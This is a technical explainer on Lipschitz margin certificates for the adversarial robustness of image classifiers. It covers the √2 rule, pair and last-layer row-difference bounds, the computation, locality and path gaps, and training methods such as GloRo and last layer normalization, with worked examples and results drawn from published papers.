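# Tighter Lipschitz margin certificates: bounds for pairs of classes and for single inputs

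## What a Lipschitz margin certificate computes

A Lipschitz margin certificate is a proof that changing a particular input by less than a given distance cannot change the class a classifier predicts for it. The classifier is typically a neural network that classifies images. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network gets wrong even though they differ from ordinary ones by an amount too small to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which named adversarial examples, proposed measuring a network's instability by how much each of its layers can stretch the difference between two inputs.

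Many defences have worked against existing attacks and then failed against better ones. A certificate does not depend on any attack, since it covers every perturbation up to the stated distance. A Lipschitz margin certificate also takes little computation. Exact verification of networks with the common ReLU activation is NP-complete, but *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports certifying predictions for the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in 0.4 seconds.

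### Logits, perturbations and Lipschitz bounds

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks then turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax, but the certificate can ignore this step because it preserves their order. Here f(x) is the vector of logits at input x, f_i(x) is the logit of class i, and y is the predicted class. The margin over a rival class i is f_y(x) − f_i(x). When no rival is named, "the margin" means the margin over the runner-up.

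A perturbation δ is a change added to the input. Its size here is the ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common test radius is 36/255, or about 0.141. A perturbation of this size could shift one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each.

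The link between input and output is the Lipschitz constant. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, define it as the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. A Lipschitz bound is any number provably at least as large. Certificates work with bounds because computing the constant itself is NP-hard in general, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note in their survey of the field. Too large a bound merely costs radius. A number below the true constant destroys the proof.

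The standard bound for a network comes from its layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias, which cancels when one subtracts two outputs. The most it can stretch a difference is therefore the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. Convolutions are linear too, so the same holds for them. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, never increases a distance and has constant 1. When one layer feeds the next, the worst-case stretches multiply, and a plain network of K linear layers with ReLUs between them satisfies

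L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖.

This product is a global bound, meaning that it holds for all inputs, so it can be computed once after training and reused for every certificate. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) extends the method to branching networks. If two branches have bounds L₁ and L₂, the combined bound is L₁ + L₂ when the network adds their outputs and √(L₁² + L₂²) when it concatenates them.

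The product of the layers' spectral norms is usually larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but applying both layers returns every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Li and colleagues warn that the bound is likely to be very loose in modern networks, which have many layers.

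Computing the spectral norm of a matrix W exactly takes time proportional to the cube of its width, so practitioners estimate it with power iteration. This method starts from a random vector u, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value gradually dominates and ‖Wu‖ approaches the spectral norm. Luo and colleagues give an error of order (σ₂/σ₁)^T after T rounds, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. This factor falls to about a thousandth after ten rounds if σ₂/σ₁ is one half, but is still 0.37 after a hundred rounds if the ratio is 0.99. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early can make a certificate unsound.

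Tsuzuku and colleagues run the layer forward on u and obtain the transposed multiplication from the gradient of ‖Wu‖², so a convolution doesn't have to be written out as a matrix. They compare the added computation to that of one more image in the training batch.

### The √2 rule

Let e_y be the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, and e_i the same for a rival class i. The difference between the two logits is then an inner product with the output vector:

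f_y(x) − f_i(x) = (e_y − e_i)·f(x).

Adding δ to the input changes this difference by

(e_y − e_i)·(f(x + δ) − f(x)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the change is at most

‖e_y − e_i‖·‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

The vector e_y − e_i has one entry equal to 1, one equal to −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √2. The other factor is at most L·‖δ‖ by the definition of a Lipschitz bound. Hence

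f_y(x + δ) − f_i(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x) − f_i(x) − √2·L·‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the logit difference divided by √2·L. All rivals share this denominator, so the one with the smallest difference, the runner-up, decides the result:

certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

The factor is √2 rather than 2 because L bounds the change in the whole output vector. If the top logit fell by L·‖δ‖ and the rival rose by the same amount, the gap would shrink by 2·L·‖δ‖, but the output vector would have moved by more than L·‖δ‖, which is the maximum. In the worst possible case, the top logit falls by L·‖δ‖/√2, the rival rises by the same amount, and the other logits don't change, so the gap shrinks by √2·L·‖δ‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the rule by maximising the sum of two changes whose squares sum to at most (L·‖δ‖)². Li and colleagues also prove it for other norms,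 where the factor becomes 2^((p−1)/p): 1 for the ℓ1 norm, √2 for ℓ2, and 2 in the limit for the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest entry in absolute value.

For L = 1, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.707. Certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) also reports results at radii of 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255, which require margins of about 0.4, 0.6 and 1.41.

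The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so a large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it does the same to L, so the radii don't change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. For a conventionally trained ResNet-56, the margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other classifier is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its output never moves further than its input does. Its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24, which by the √2 rule requires a margin of only 0.34.

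### Certified accuracy as the measure of gain

A certificate shows that the network's prediction stays the same throughout a ball around x, but that prediction can be wrong. The usual metric is therefore certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least ε. Leino and colleagues call it verified-robust accuracy, and it is also called certified robust accuracy in other papers.

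Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the network of Leino and colleagues classified 77.0% of test images correctly, and 69.2% under a gradient-based attack with perturbations of size up to 36/255. Its certified accuracy at that radius was 58.4%, so the predictions for up to 10.8% of the images may be robust even though the certificate can't prove it. These figures don't show how many of those images a tighter bound could certify, since a stronger attack would also narrow the gap.

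The size of the Lipschitz bound is a poor substitute for certified accuracy. A network that gives every input the same logits has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless. Even on a fixed network, a smaller bound helps certify only some additional inputs at a given radius. Suppose L = 1, ε = 36/255, and a refinement cuts the denominator √2·L by a quarter. The margin an input needs falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and certified accuracy rises by the share of inputs that are correctly classified with margins between those values. If there are few such inputs, certified accuracy at that radius barely changes, although every input's certified radius grows by a third.

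A network with a looser bound can still have higher certified accuracy than a different network with a tighter one. On the same CIFAR-10 test, Leino and colleagues beat an earlier method that reached 51.3% using local bounds, which hold only near a given input and are normally tighter. They suspect that their training objective was better. Recent work on 1-Lipschitz networks also measures improvement by certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters on the large image collection ImageNet and reports a gain of up to 8% at ε = 1.

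### How the bound enters training

For a conventionally trained network, the √2 rule gives radii too small to be useful, because ordinary training does nothing to limit the product of spectral norms. Two losses have shaped how networks are trained for the certificate, and both build the required margin into the logits.

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, adds √2·ε·L to every logit except that of the true class and then applies the usual classification loss. The true class then has the largest logit only if its margin exceeds √2·ε·L, which is the condition for a certificate at ε. Because L is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can meet this condition by raising margins, lowering L, or both. On a small image classifier, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For these figures, they used a variant of the rule based on differences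 between last-layer rows. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that the target ε has to stay moderate, because an extreme value makes constant functions the best solution.

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, keeps the existing logits and adds one for an extra class that means "cannot certify". In the √2 form, which Brau and colleagues use in their tutorial, the extra logit is the runner-up's logit plus √2·ε·L. The original paper uses what we can call the sum rule, which adds ε·(L_y + L_i) to each rival's logit and takes the largest result, where L_y and L_i are Lipschitz bounds for the logits of the predicted class y and the rival i. The network is then trained like any other classifier. The extra class is never the correct label, so the loss penalizes the network whenever it fails to certify a correct prediction. At test time, an input is certified if the extra class does not have the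 largest logit.

If the logits are 3.0 for the true class, 2.9 for the runner-up and 1.0 for a third class, with L = 1 and ε = 36/255, Lipschitz-margin training changes them to 3.0, 3.1 and 1.2, so the true class no longer has the highest logit. GloRo keeps the original three logits and adds a fourth of 3.1, which becomes the highest. Both losses penalise the same failure, but their gradients differ. Lipschitz-margin training also penalises the third class, even though its boundary is far from the input. Leino and colleagues list avoiding this as one of GloRo's advantages.

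### What the denominator leaves out

The denominator √2·L is the same for every prediction the network makes. It does not account for three things that affect how fast a particular margin can shrink.

The √2 rule divides the margin by the same amount whichever two classes compete. But the logits for cat and dog may depend on much the same features and rise and fall together, so that their difference changes slowly, while the logits for cat and lorry may behave quite differently. A pair bound L_ij is computed for the difference between two particular logits, so the divisor can vary from pair to pair, and the class that limits the radius is not necessarily the runner-up.

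The product bound also ignores direction in the last layer. A given logit difference depends on the features from the backbone (the rest of the network) only through the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix, but the bound uses the largest factor by which the layer stretches a vector in any direction.

A global bound also doesn't depend on where the input lies. It has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space, however far that is from any real image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observe that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions alone would determine its global constant, which the certificate would apply even to inputs in the middle of a flat region.

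Their own certificate, published a year before the paper on Lipschitz-margin training, takes account of all three. For a chosen distance R it guarantees the prediction up to the smaller of R and

min over rivals i of (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / max ‖∇f_y(z) − ∇f_i(z)‖,

where the maximum runs over all points z within distance R of x, and one is free to pick the R that gives the best result. The denominator belongs to one pair of classes. It contains the difference of their gradients, so whatever the two logits have in common cancels, and it covers only a ball around the input. The cap at R is the price of that last restriction, since a bound that holds inside a ball proves nothing outside it. For linear classifiers the result is exact.

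The maximum is hard to compute for deep networks. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper bounds on it for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and reported that the computation grows rapidly with more layers because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment. The √2 rule avoids that computation by replacing the maximum with √2·L, which is never smaller. Pair bounds, last-layer row differences and local bounds each remove part of the gap between √2·L and the maximum, with more computation than the √2 rule but less than computing the maximum.

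## Measuring where a certificate loses radius

How much radius each refinement can recover depends on the network, and some refinements take a lot of computation. So it makes sense to first estimate, for the given network, how much radius the certificate loses at each step between the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction and the certified radius.

### The chain of inequalities

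Take one input x and a single rival class. In this section every constant refers to the difference between the two logits, so a certified radius is the margin divided by the constant. Under the √2 rule the computed constant is √2·L. Tsuzuku and colleagues put the possible certificates in order:

margin / L_computed ≤ margin / L_global ≤ margin / L_local ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation.

L_computed is the Lipschitz bound in use. L_global is the true Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, and L_local is the true constant inside a ball around x that extends to the nearest decision boundary. With several rival classes, each of the first three terms becomes a minimum over those classes.

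Dividing the larger side of each inequality by the smaller side gives three ratios, and their product is the total factor by which the certificate underestimates the radius.

We can call the ratio L_computed / L_global the computation gap. It exists because multiplying spectral norms overstates the constant, as in the earlier example of two layers that undo each other. Pair bounds and last-layer row differences reduce this gap, as does a global bound tighter than the product of norms, such as LipLT.

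The locality gap is L_global / L_local. On a fixed network only a local bound can close it.

The remaining factor is the path gap. If the nearest boundary lies at distance d, the margin falls to zero over that distance, so its average slope is margin / d. L_local is the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, and the path gap is L_local divided by the average slope. A tighter bound on L_local cannot reduce this gap, because the gap already uses the exact value. For two classes, Brau and colleagues describe networks called signed distance classifiers, which have no path gap. The gradient of these networks' logit difference has length 1 all the way to the boundary, so the certificate equals the distance.

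Suppose the margin at x is 1. Towards the boundary it falls with slope 0.5 for a distance of 1, then with slope 2 for another 0.25, until it reaches zero. Somewhere far from x the slope is 4, and the computed bound is 8. The four terms of the chain are then 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25, which gives a computation gap of 2, a locality gap of 2 and a path gap of 2.5. A smaller ball can certify a larger radius here. If the slope is at most 0.5 everywhere within distance 1 of x, the margin divided by the constant for that ball is 2. The certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko is capped at the radius of the ball, so it guarantees a radius of 1 instead of 0.5.

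### Estimating the terms

The margin and L_computed are known exactly, but the other quantities require a search. For L_local, Tsuzuku and colleagues added random noise with a typical length of about 1 to the input, measured the length of the gradient there, repeated this 100 times and kept the largest value. They estimated L_global as the largest of these local values over all the inputs they tested. To estimate the smallest adversarial perturbation, they used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and steps towards the nearest boundary of that approximation.

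Leino and colleagues searched for two points x₁ and x₂ that maximise the ratio of the change in a logit difference to the distance ‖x₁ − x₂‖. To estimate the global Lipschitz constant, they ran 7,500 gradient steps from each of 100 random pairs of test images and kept the largest ratio. To estimate the local constant, they kept both points inside the ε-ball around a test image, ran 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 100 images.

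Either search returns a slope that the network attains, so it can underestimate the constant but not overestimate it, and a certificate cannot rely on the result. An attack has the same weakness, since it finds a perturbation that works but may miss a shorter one. Luo and colleagues note that CLEVER, which extrapolates the local constant from sampled gradients using extreme value theory, gives estimates that are tighter than proven bounds but are not formal certificates. Mixed-integer programming can compute the local constant of a ReLU network exactly, but only for small networks.

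These errors also affect the diagnosis. If the search misses the steepest place, the computation gap looks larger than it is. The locality gap can come out too large or too small, because both of its terms are estimates. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the last inequality need not hold for estimated constants. The total loss is safer to measure, by dividing the size of the perturbation an attack finds by the certified radius. This ratio uses no estimated constant and can only overstate the loss.

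### A network trained without regard to the bound

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured all three gaps on a small image classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. After ordinary training, the computation gap was 39.9, the locality gap 1.13 and the path gap 1.82. Their product is about 82, close to the ratio of about 81 between two figures reported separately, the median perturbation found by DeepFool (0.97) and the median certified radius (0.012). Removing the computation gap alone would raise a radius of 0.012 to about 0.48. Using an exact local constant as well would add only about 0.06.

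The computed bound already included last-layer row differences, so nearly all of the factor of 39.9 must come from the earlier layers.

The split between computation and locality is less certain than the figures suggest, because the search for the global constant stayed close to the test images. A steeper region elsewhere would shrink the computation gap of 39.9 and widen the locality gap by the same factor. The product of the two gaps, about 45, does not depend on the global estimate.

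They repeated the measurement on two other versions of the network. For one trained on adversarial examples, they report only the path gap, which exceeded 2.4, so even an exact local constant would have certified less than half the distance at which the attack succeeded. For one trained with their Lipschitz-margin loss, the gaps were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The perturbation found was a median of 1.72 times the certified radius, compared with roughly 80 times before, so training with this loss had removed most of the slack that a tighter bound could have recovered.

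### Networks trained for a small global bound

Leino and colleagues made similar measurements for GloRo networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The table adds their conventionally trained MNIST network for comparison. The gaps are ratios of the values in the preceding columns.

| Network | Computed global bound | Global constant found | Mean local constant found | Computation gap | Locality gap |
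|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, conventional | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 | about 390 | 8.2 |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 7.4 |

On MNIST, training for the certificate cut the computation gap from about 390 to 1.2 and the locality gap from 8.2 to 2.4. The locality gap is now the larger of the two, as it is for the GloRo networks on the other two datasets. This is plausible because the loss penalises a large computed bound directly, which pushes the weights towards values for which the product of norms is nearly tight. The loss does not require the network to be equally steep everywhere, although in principle it could be. Leino and colleagues prove that a network with a suitable global constant can certify any finite set of inputs that another network certifies with local constants.

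The margin-trained network of Tsuzuku and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern, since its locality gap was only 1.02. Both the networks and the searches differ, and a global search that stays close to the data tends to find a small locality gap. The figures of Leino and colleagues are better evidence on this point.

The paper's figures have weaknesses too. The appendix defines both lower bounds for the difference between two logits, but the paper does not say whether the computed bound is also for that difference. If it is a sum of two single-logit bounds, part of the computation gap comes from treating the logits separately. The paper also warns that the search becomes harder as the number of input dimensions grows, so some of the apparent slack on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet may arise because the search missed the steepest points. The local figure is a mean over 100 images, so it does not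 show how much the results vary between images.

The locality gap also depends on the activation. The GloRo networks in the table use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs, instead of ReLU. With ReLU the gap was much smaller, at 1.4 on MNIST and 2.2 on Tiny-ImageNet, but the best ReLU networks had certified accuracies about 11 and 7 percentage points lower. The gap compares a network only with itself, so a small gap does not mean that the network is good.

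### Measurements from 2025

More recent work replaces some of the estimates with proven bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) compares the product of norms with bounds from semidefinite programming, a convex optimisation method that accounts for how neighbouring layers interact. On randomly generated ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer, the product was 6.4 times the best-known semidefinite bound, LipSDP, at 5 layers and about 11,500 times at 25 layers. LipSDP is itself an upper bound on the global constant, so the true computation gap is at least that large. The ratios may differ for trained networks, but the growth with depth is what one would expect if each additional layer multiplies the slack.

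They also computed certified local bounds for a fully connected MNIST network trained with a penalty on large derivatives. Over 20 sampled images, the mean certified radius was 6.14 times the one from the product of norms. This comparison combines the computation and locality gaps, so a tighter global bound might have achieved part of the gain.

The gain from a local bound depends heavily on the size of the ball. For a random five-layer network, the product of norms was 67. Xu and Sivaranjani's tightest local bound was 9.2 in a ball of radius 1 and 1.6 in a ball of radius 0.2. At radius 1/625 it was 0.235, which is the length of the gradient at the centre and therefore the lowest possible value. But a bound for that ball cannot certify a radius larger than 1/625, however flat the network is inside it. The locality gap should therefore be measured in balls of the radius one wants to certify.

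In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in certified accuracy. Their verifier bounds the logit difference over the whole ball directly, without using a Lipschitz constant, so it can recover radius from all three gaps. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters, the product of norms certified 47.5% of the images and their verifier certified 63.5%. The verifier took 73 seconds, while the product of norms took almost no time. The Lipschitz certificate therefore lost at least 16 percentage points to slack.

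In the same test, three established verifiers that also work locally certified only 2.5%, 5.0% and 6.0%, far fewer than the global product. Chiu and colleagues explain that these verifiers enclose the ℓ2 ball in a box. For an input with n values, the box's corners lie √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image. A large locality gap shows that a good local bound would help, but the bound a particular method computes may still be looser than the global one.

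### Turning the gaps into a decision

The gaps are ratios of radii, but the aim is usually to raise certified accuracy at a fixed ε. The most useful diagnosis therefore puts the estimated constants into the certificate and counts the inputs that would pass. Leino and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-10 network. Replacing the computed bound of 15.8 with the 11.0 found by search would raise certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 from 58% to 64%.

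Because 11.0 may be below the true constant, 64% is the most that any single global constant could certify for that network. Using the true constant could therefore recover at most about half of the 10.8 points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Recovering the rest, if any certificate can, would require pair bounds, local bounds or a method that avoids Lipschitz constants.

The same substitution works for each refinement. One starts by attacking the network at the target ε, because no certified accuracy can exceed the accuracy under attack. Searching for the global Lipschitz constant of each pair of classes then gives a ceiling on the certified accuracy that pair bounds can reach. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs, but Tiny-ImageNet has 19,900, so on Tiny-ImageNet one would search only the pairs that limit the radius of some test image. Searching inside the ε-ball of each input gives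 the ceiling for local bounds. If a ceiling is barely above the present certified accuracy, that refinement isn't worth implementing. A high ceiling is weaker evidence that a refinement is worthwhile, because the search may have missed steep places and a provable bound will be looser than the estimate.

A result measured at one ε may not hold at another. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that classify every pixel of an image, reports that the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as ε grew. One of its explanations is that the certificate must assume the worst-case change in the outputs, which becomes less feasible as perturbations grow. Another is that accuracy under attack overestimates robustness.

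The diagnosis can also show that the network, rather than the certificate, limits certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, using a different architecture and loss from Leino and colleagues' network. The older network's accuracy under attack was only 69.2%, so no certificate for it could have reached 70.6%.

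## Using the differences between last-layer rows

The refinement that requires the least computation changes only how the certificate handles the last layer. This layer is linear in most classifiers, so one can calculate exactly how fast the gap between any two logits can shrink as the layer's input changes. Certifying an input still takes little more than one forward pass because the backbone keeps its single global bound.

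### The certificate

Let g(x) be the vector of features that the backbone passes to the last layer, and let L_b be a Lipschitz bound for the backbone. The last layer has a weight matrix W with one row w_i for each class and a bias b_i, so the difference between two logits is

f_y(x) − f_i(x) = (w_y − w_i)·g(x) + b_y − b_i.

A perturbation δ leaves the biases alone and moves the features by at most L_b·‖δ‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the logit difference then changes by at most ‖w_y − w_i‖·L_b·‖δ‖. The prediction cannot change while this amount is smaller than the logit difference for every rival, which gives

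certified radius = min over rivals i of (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / (L_b·‖w_y − w_i‖).

This is Proposition 2 of Tsuzuku and colleagues, who state it next to the √2 rule. The product L_b·‖w_y − w_i‖ is the simplest kind of pair bound, since only the last-layer factor depends on the pair. Leino and colleagues call their sum rule, L_y + L_i, conservative, and prove in an appendix that GloRo stays valid if any pair bound L_yi replaces the sum.

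The feature vectors for which classes y and i have equal logits form a hyperplane, and (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖w_y − w_i‖ is the distance from g(x) to that hyperplane. The smallest of these distances over all classes i ≠ y is exactly how far the features must move before the prediction can change. The input must therefore move at least that distance divided by L_b.

The last layer therefore no longer adds any slack. No certificate that uses only g(x) and L_b from the backbone can guarantee a larger radius. Another backbone with the same features at x and the same bound could move those features straight towards the nearest hyperplane at the full rate L_b, and its prediction would change at exactly the certified radius. A larger radius requires more information about the earlier layers, for example from a pair bound that follows each logit difference back through the whole network.

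### Comparison with the simpler rules

The row-difference certificate is never smaller than the √2 rule with the product bound L = L_b·‖W‖. The difference w_y − w_i is what the transpose of W produces from the vector e_y − e_i, which has length √2. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so

‖w_y − w_i‖ ≤ √2·‖W‖.

Every denominator is then at most √2·L, so every quotient, including the smallest, is at least the margin divided by √2·L.

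For the sum rule, the bound on a single logit is L_i = L_b·‖w_i‖. The triangle inequality gives ‖w_y − w_i‖ ≤ ‖w_y‖ + ‖w_i‖, so the bound from the row difference is again never looser. The two sides are equal only if the rows point in opposite directions or one of them is zero.

Both comparisons assume the same backbone bound. A method that bounds the whole network at once, such as LipSDP, may give an L smaller than L_b·‖W‖, and the √2 rule with that L can certify a larger radius than the row differences do. Both radii are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

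An example with three classes and two features shows how much the rules can differ. The backbone bound is 1, there are no biases, and the last-layer rows are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). For an input with features (0.3, −0.6), the logits are 0.30, −0.12 and −0.30, so the network predicts class 1, with a margin of 0.42 over class 2 and a difference of 0.60 from class 3.

The spectral norm of W is about 1.654, so the √2 rule divides 0.42 by √2 × 1.654 ≈ 2.34 and certifies a radius of 0.18. All three rows have length 1, so the sum rule divides both margins, 0.42 for class 2 and 0.60 for class 3, by 2 and certifies the smaller result, 0.21. The row differences have norms ‖w_1 − w_2‖ = 0.632 and ‖w_1 − w_3‖ = 2, which give 0.42 / 0.632 = 0.66 for class 2 and 0.60 / 2 = 0.30 for class 3. The certified radius is the smaller of these, 0.30, which is two thirds more than under the √2 rule.

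Class 3 limits the radius although class 2 is the runner-up. The rows of classes 1 and 2 point in similar directions, so the small margin between them closes slowly. Classes 1 and 3 have opposite rows, so movement along the first feature changes the difference between their logits twice as fast as it changes either logit. A program that checked only the runner-up would report a radius of 0.66, which is wrong because moving the features by 0.30, to (0, −0.6), gives classes 1 and 3 the same logit.

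### When the rows leave nothing to gain

If the rows of W are orthonormal (of length 1 and perpendicular to one another), then ‖W‖ = 1 and every pair of rows is √2 apart. The row differences then give the same radius as the √2 rule. The sum rule would divide by 2 instead of √2, giving a radius 29% smaller.

The second case is a regular simplex, in which K rows of equal length r all form the same, widest possible angle with each other. The inner product of any two rows is then −r²/(K − 1), so ‖W‖ = r·√(K/(K − 1)). The distance between any two rows is r·√(2K/(K − 1)), which is again √2·‖W‖.

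The differences between last-layer rows all have norm √2·‖W‖ exactly when the rows have equal lengths and every pair of rows has the same inner product, which must be zero or negative. Any other last layer gives a smaller denominator for at least one pair of classes, though that pair may not be the one that limits the certificate for a given input.

Part of the gain comes from cancelling whatever the rows have in common. Adding the same vector to every row adds the same amount to every logit. This changes neither the predictions nor the row differences, but it can make ‖W‖ arbitrarily large. Subtracting the mean row from every row captures this part of the gain while keeping the √2 rule, and it never increases ‖W‖. In the example above, it raises the radius only from 0.18 to 0.19. The rest of the gain comes from differences between pairs.

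The gain from using row differences also depends on the number of classes. For K random rows of length 1 with m features, ‖W‖ is about 1 + √(K/m), while two rows are typically about √2 apart. Replacing the √2 rule with row differences would then increase a typical quotient by about 7% for 10 classes and 2,048 features, and by about 49% for 1,000 classes and 4,096 features. Trained rows are not random, but the calculation suggests that the √2 rule becomes looser as classes are added to a last layer without orthonormal rows.

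### Cost

All the distances between rows follow from the Gram matrix G = W·Wᵀ, whose entry G_ij is the inner product of rows i and j:

‖w_i − w_j‖² = G_ii + G_jj − 2·G_ij.

Computing G means applying the last layer to its own K rows, which takes about as long as running that layer on K inputs and is done once per network. Each certificate then takes K − 1 divisions and a minimum. With 1,000 classes and 4,096 features, that is 999 divisions on top of the roughly four million multiplications that the last layer already performs. The certificate no longer needs power iteration for the last layer, but rounding errors still require care. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies these errors for certificates with a separate bound for each rival.

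In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) used row differences with 1,000 classes and certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

Memory becomes a problem before time does. The matrix of distances has a million entries for 1,000 classes but ten billion for 100,000. At that size one would compute, for each input, only the distances from the predicted class's row to the others. This takes about as much computation as the last layer.

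### Last layer normalization

Using row differences also widens the choice of networks to train. *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) works with 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks. Earlier designs made every linear layer orthogonal, including the last, so the rows of W had to be orthonormal. They did this because the √2 rule with L = 1 requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz.

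Singla and colleagues argue that this constraint interferes with learning. If a training step needs to raise the logit of one class, it has to turn that class's row, because the row's length is fixed. The other rows must then turn too, to stay perpendicular to it, which disturbs what the layer has learned about the other classes. Each row must be perpendicular to 9 others on CIFAR-10 and to 99 others on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes.

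With the row-difference certificate, only the backbone has to be 1-Lipschitz, and W can be any matrix. But when Singla and colleagues trained W without constraints, its rows often grew long and the certified radii shrank. The longer rows alone cannot explain the smaller radii, since rescaling the whole last layer leaves the radii unchanged.

The training loss probably explains this. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, falls as logit differences grow, whether or not the radii grow with them. With two classes, a logit difference of 4 gives a loss of about 0.02. Reaching that difference requires a radius of 4/√2, or about 2.8, if the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, but only 0.28 if they have length 10. Long rows therefore make the loss small while the features are still close to the boundary, and the gradient then does little to push them further away.

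Last layer normalization removes this shortcut by dividing each row by its length before computing the logits:

f_i(x) = (w_i / ‖w_i‖)·g(x) + b_i.

The certificate uses the differences between the normalized rows, so training can still point each row in any direction but cannot lower the loss by making rows longer.

This freedom hardly raises the denominators on average. Two rows of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, compared with √2 for orthonormal rows, but the mean squared distance between K rows of length 1 is at most 2K/(K − 1). For 100 classes this is 2.02, compared with 2 for orthonormal rows. If some pairs are much further apart than √2, others have to be closer.

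Singla and colleagues trained networks of eight depths (LipConvnet-5 to LipConvnet-40) in two versions, one with orthonormal rows and one with last layer normalization. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 36/255 in per cent, and the gains on both datasets in percentage points.

| Network | CIFAR-100 certified, orthonormal | CIFAR-100 certified, normalized | CIFAR-100 certified gain | CIFAR-100 clean gain | CIFAR-10 certified gain | CIFAR-10 clean gain |
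|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-5 | 27.86 | 31.93 | +4.07 | +3.15 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| LipConvnet-10 | 29.39 | 33.32 | +3.93 | +3.16 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| LipConvnet-15 | 28.81 | 33.52 | +4.71 | +4.80 | +0.58 | +0.16 |
| LipConvnet-20 | 29.34 | 33.48 | +4.14 | +3.80 | −0.43 | −0.34 |
| LipConvnet-25 | 28.59 | 32.87 | +4.28 | +2.95 | +1.04 | +1.30 |
| LipConvnet-30 | 28.74 | 32.82 | +4.08 | +3.31 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
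| LipConvnet-35 | 28.34 | 32.10 | +3.76 | +2.80 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| LipConvnet-40 | 28.00 | 29.71 | +1.71 | +1.10 | +3.88 | +2.40 |

On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose by about 4 points at every depth except the greatest. The gains persisted at larger radii. For LipConvnet-15, certified accuracy rose from 17.93% to 21.89% at 72/255 and from 10.73% to 13.76% at 108/255.

On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight networks changed by about a point or less, and two of those seven got worse. Singla and colleagues left the technique out of their main CIFAR-10 experiments. The smaller effect on CIFAR-10 fits their argument that orthonormal rows hurt more when there are many classes.

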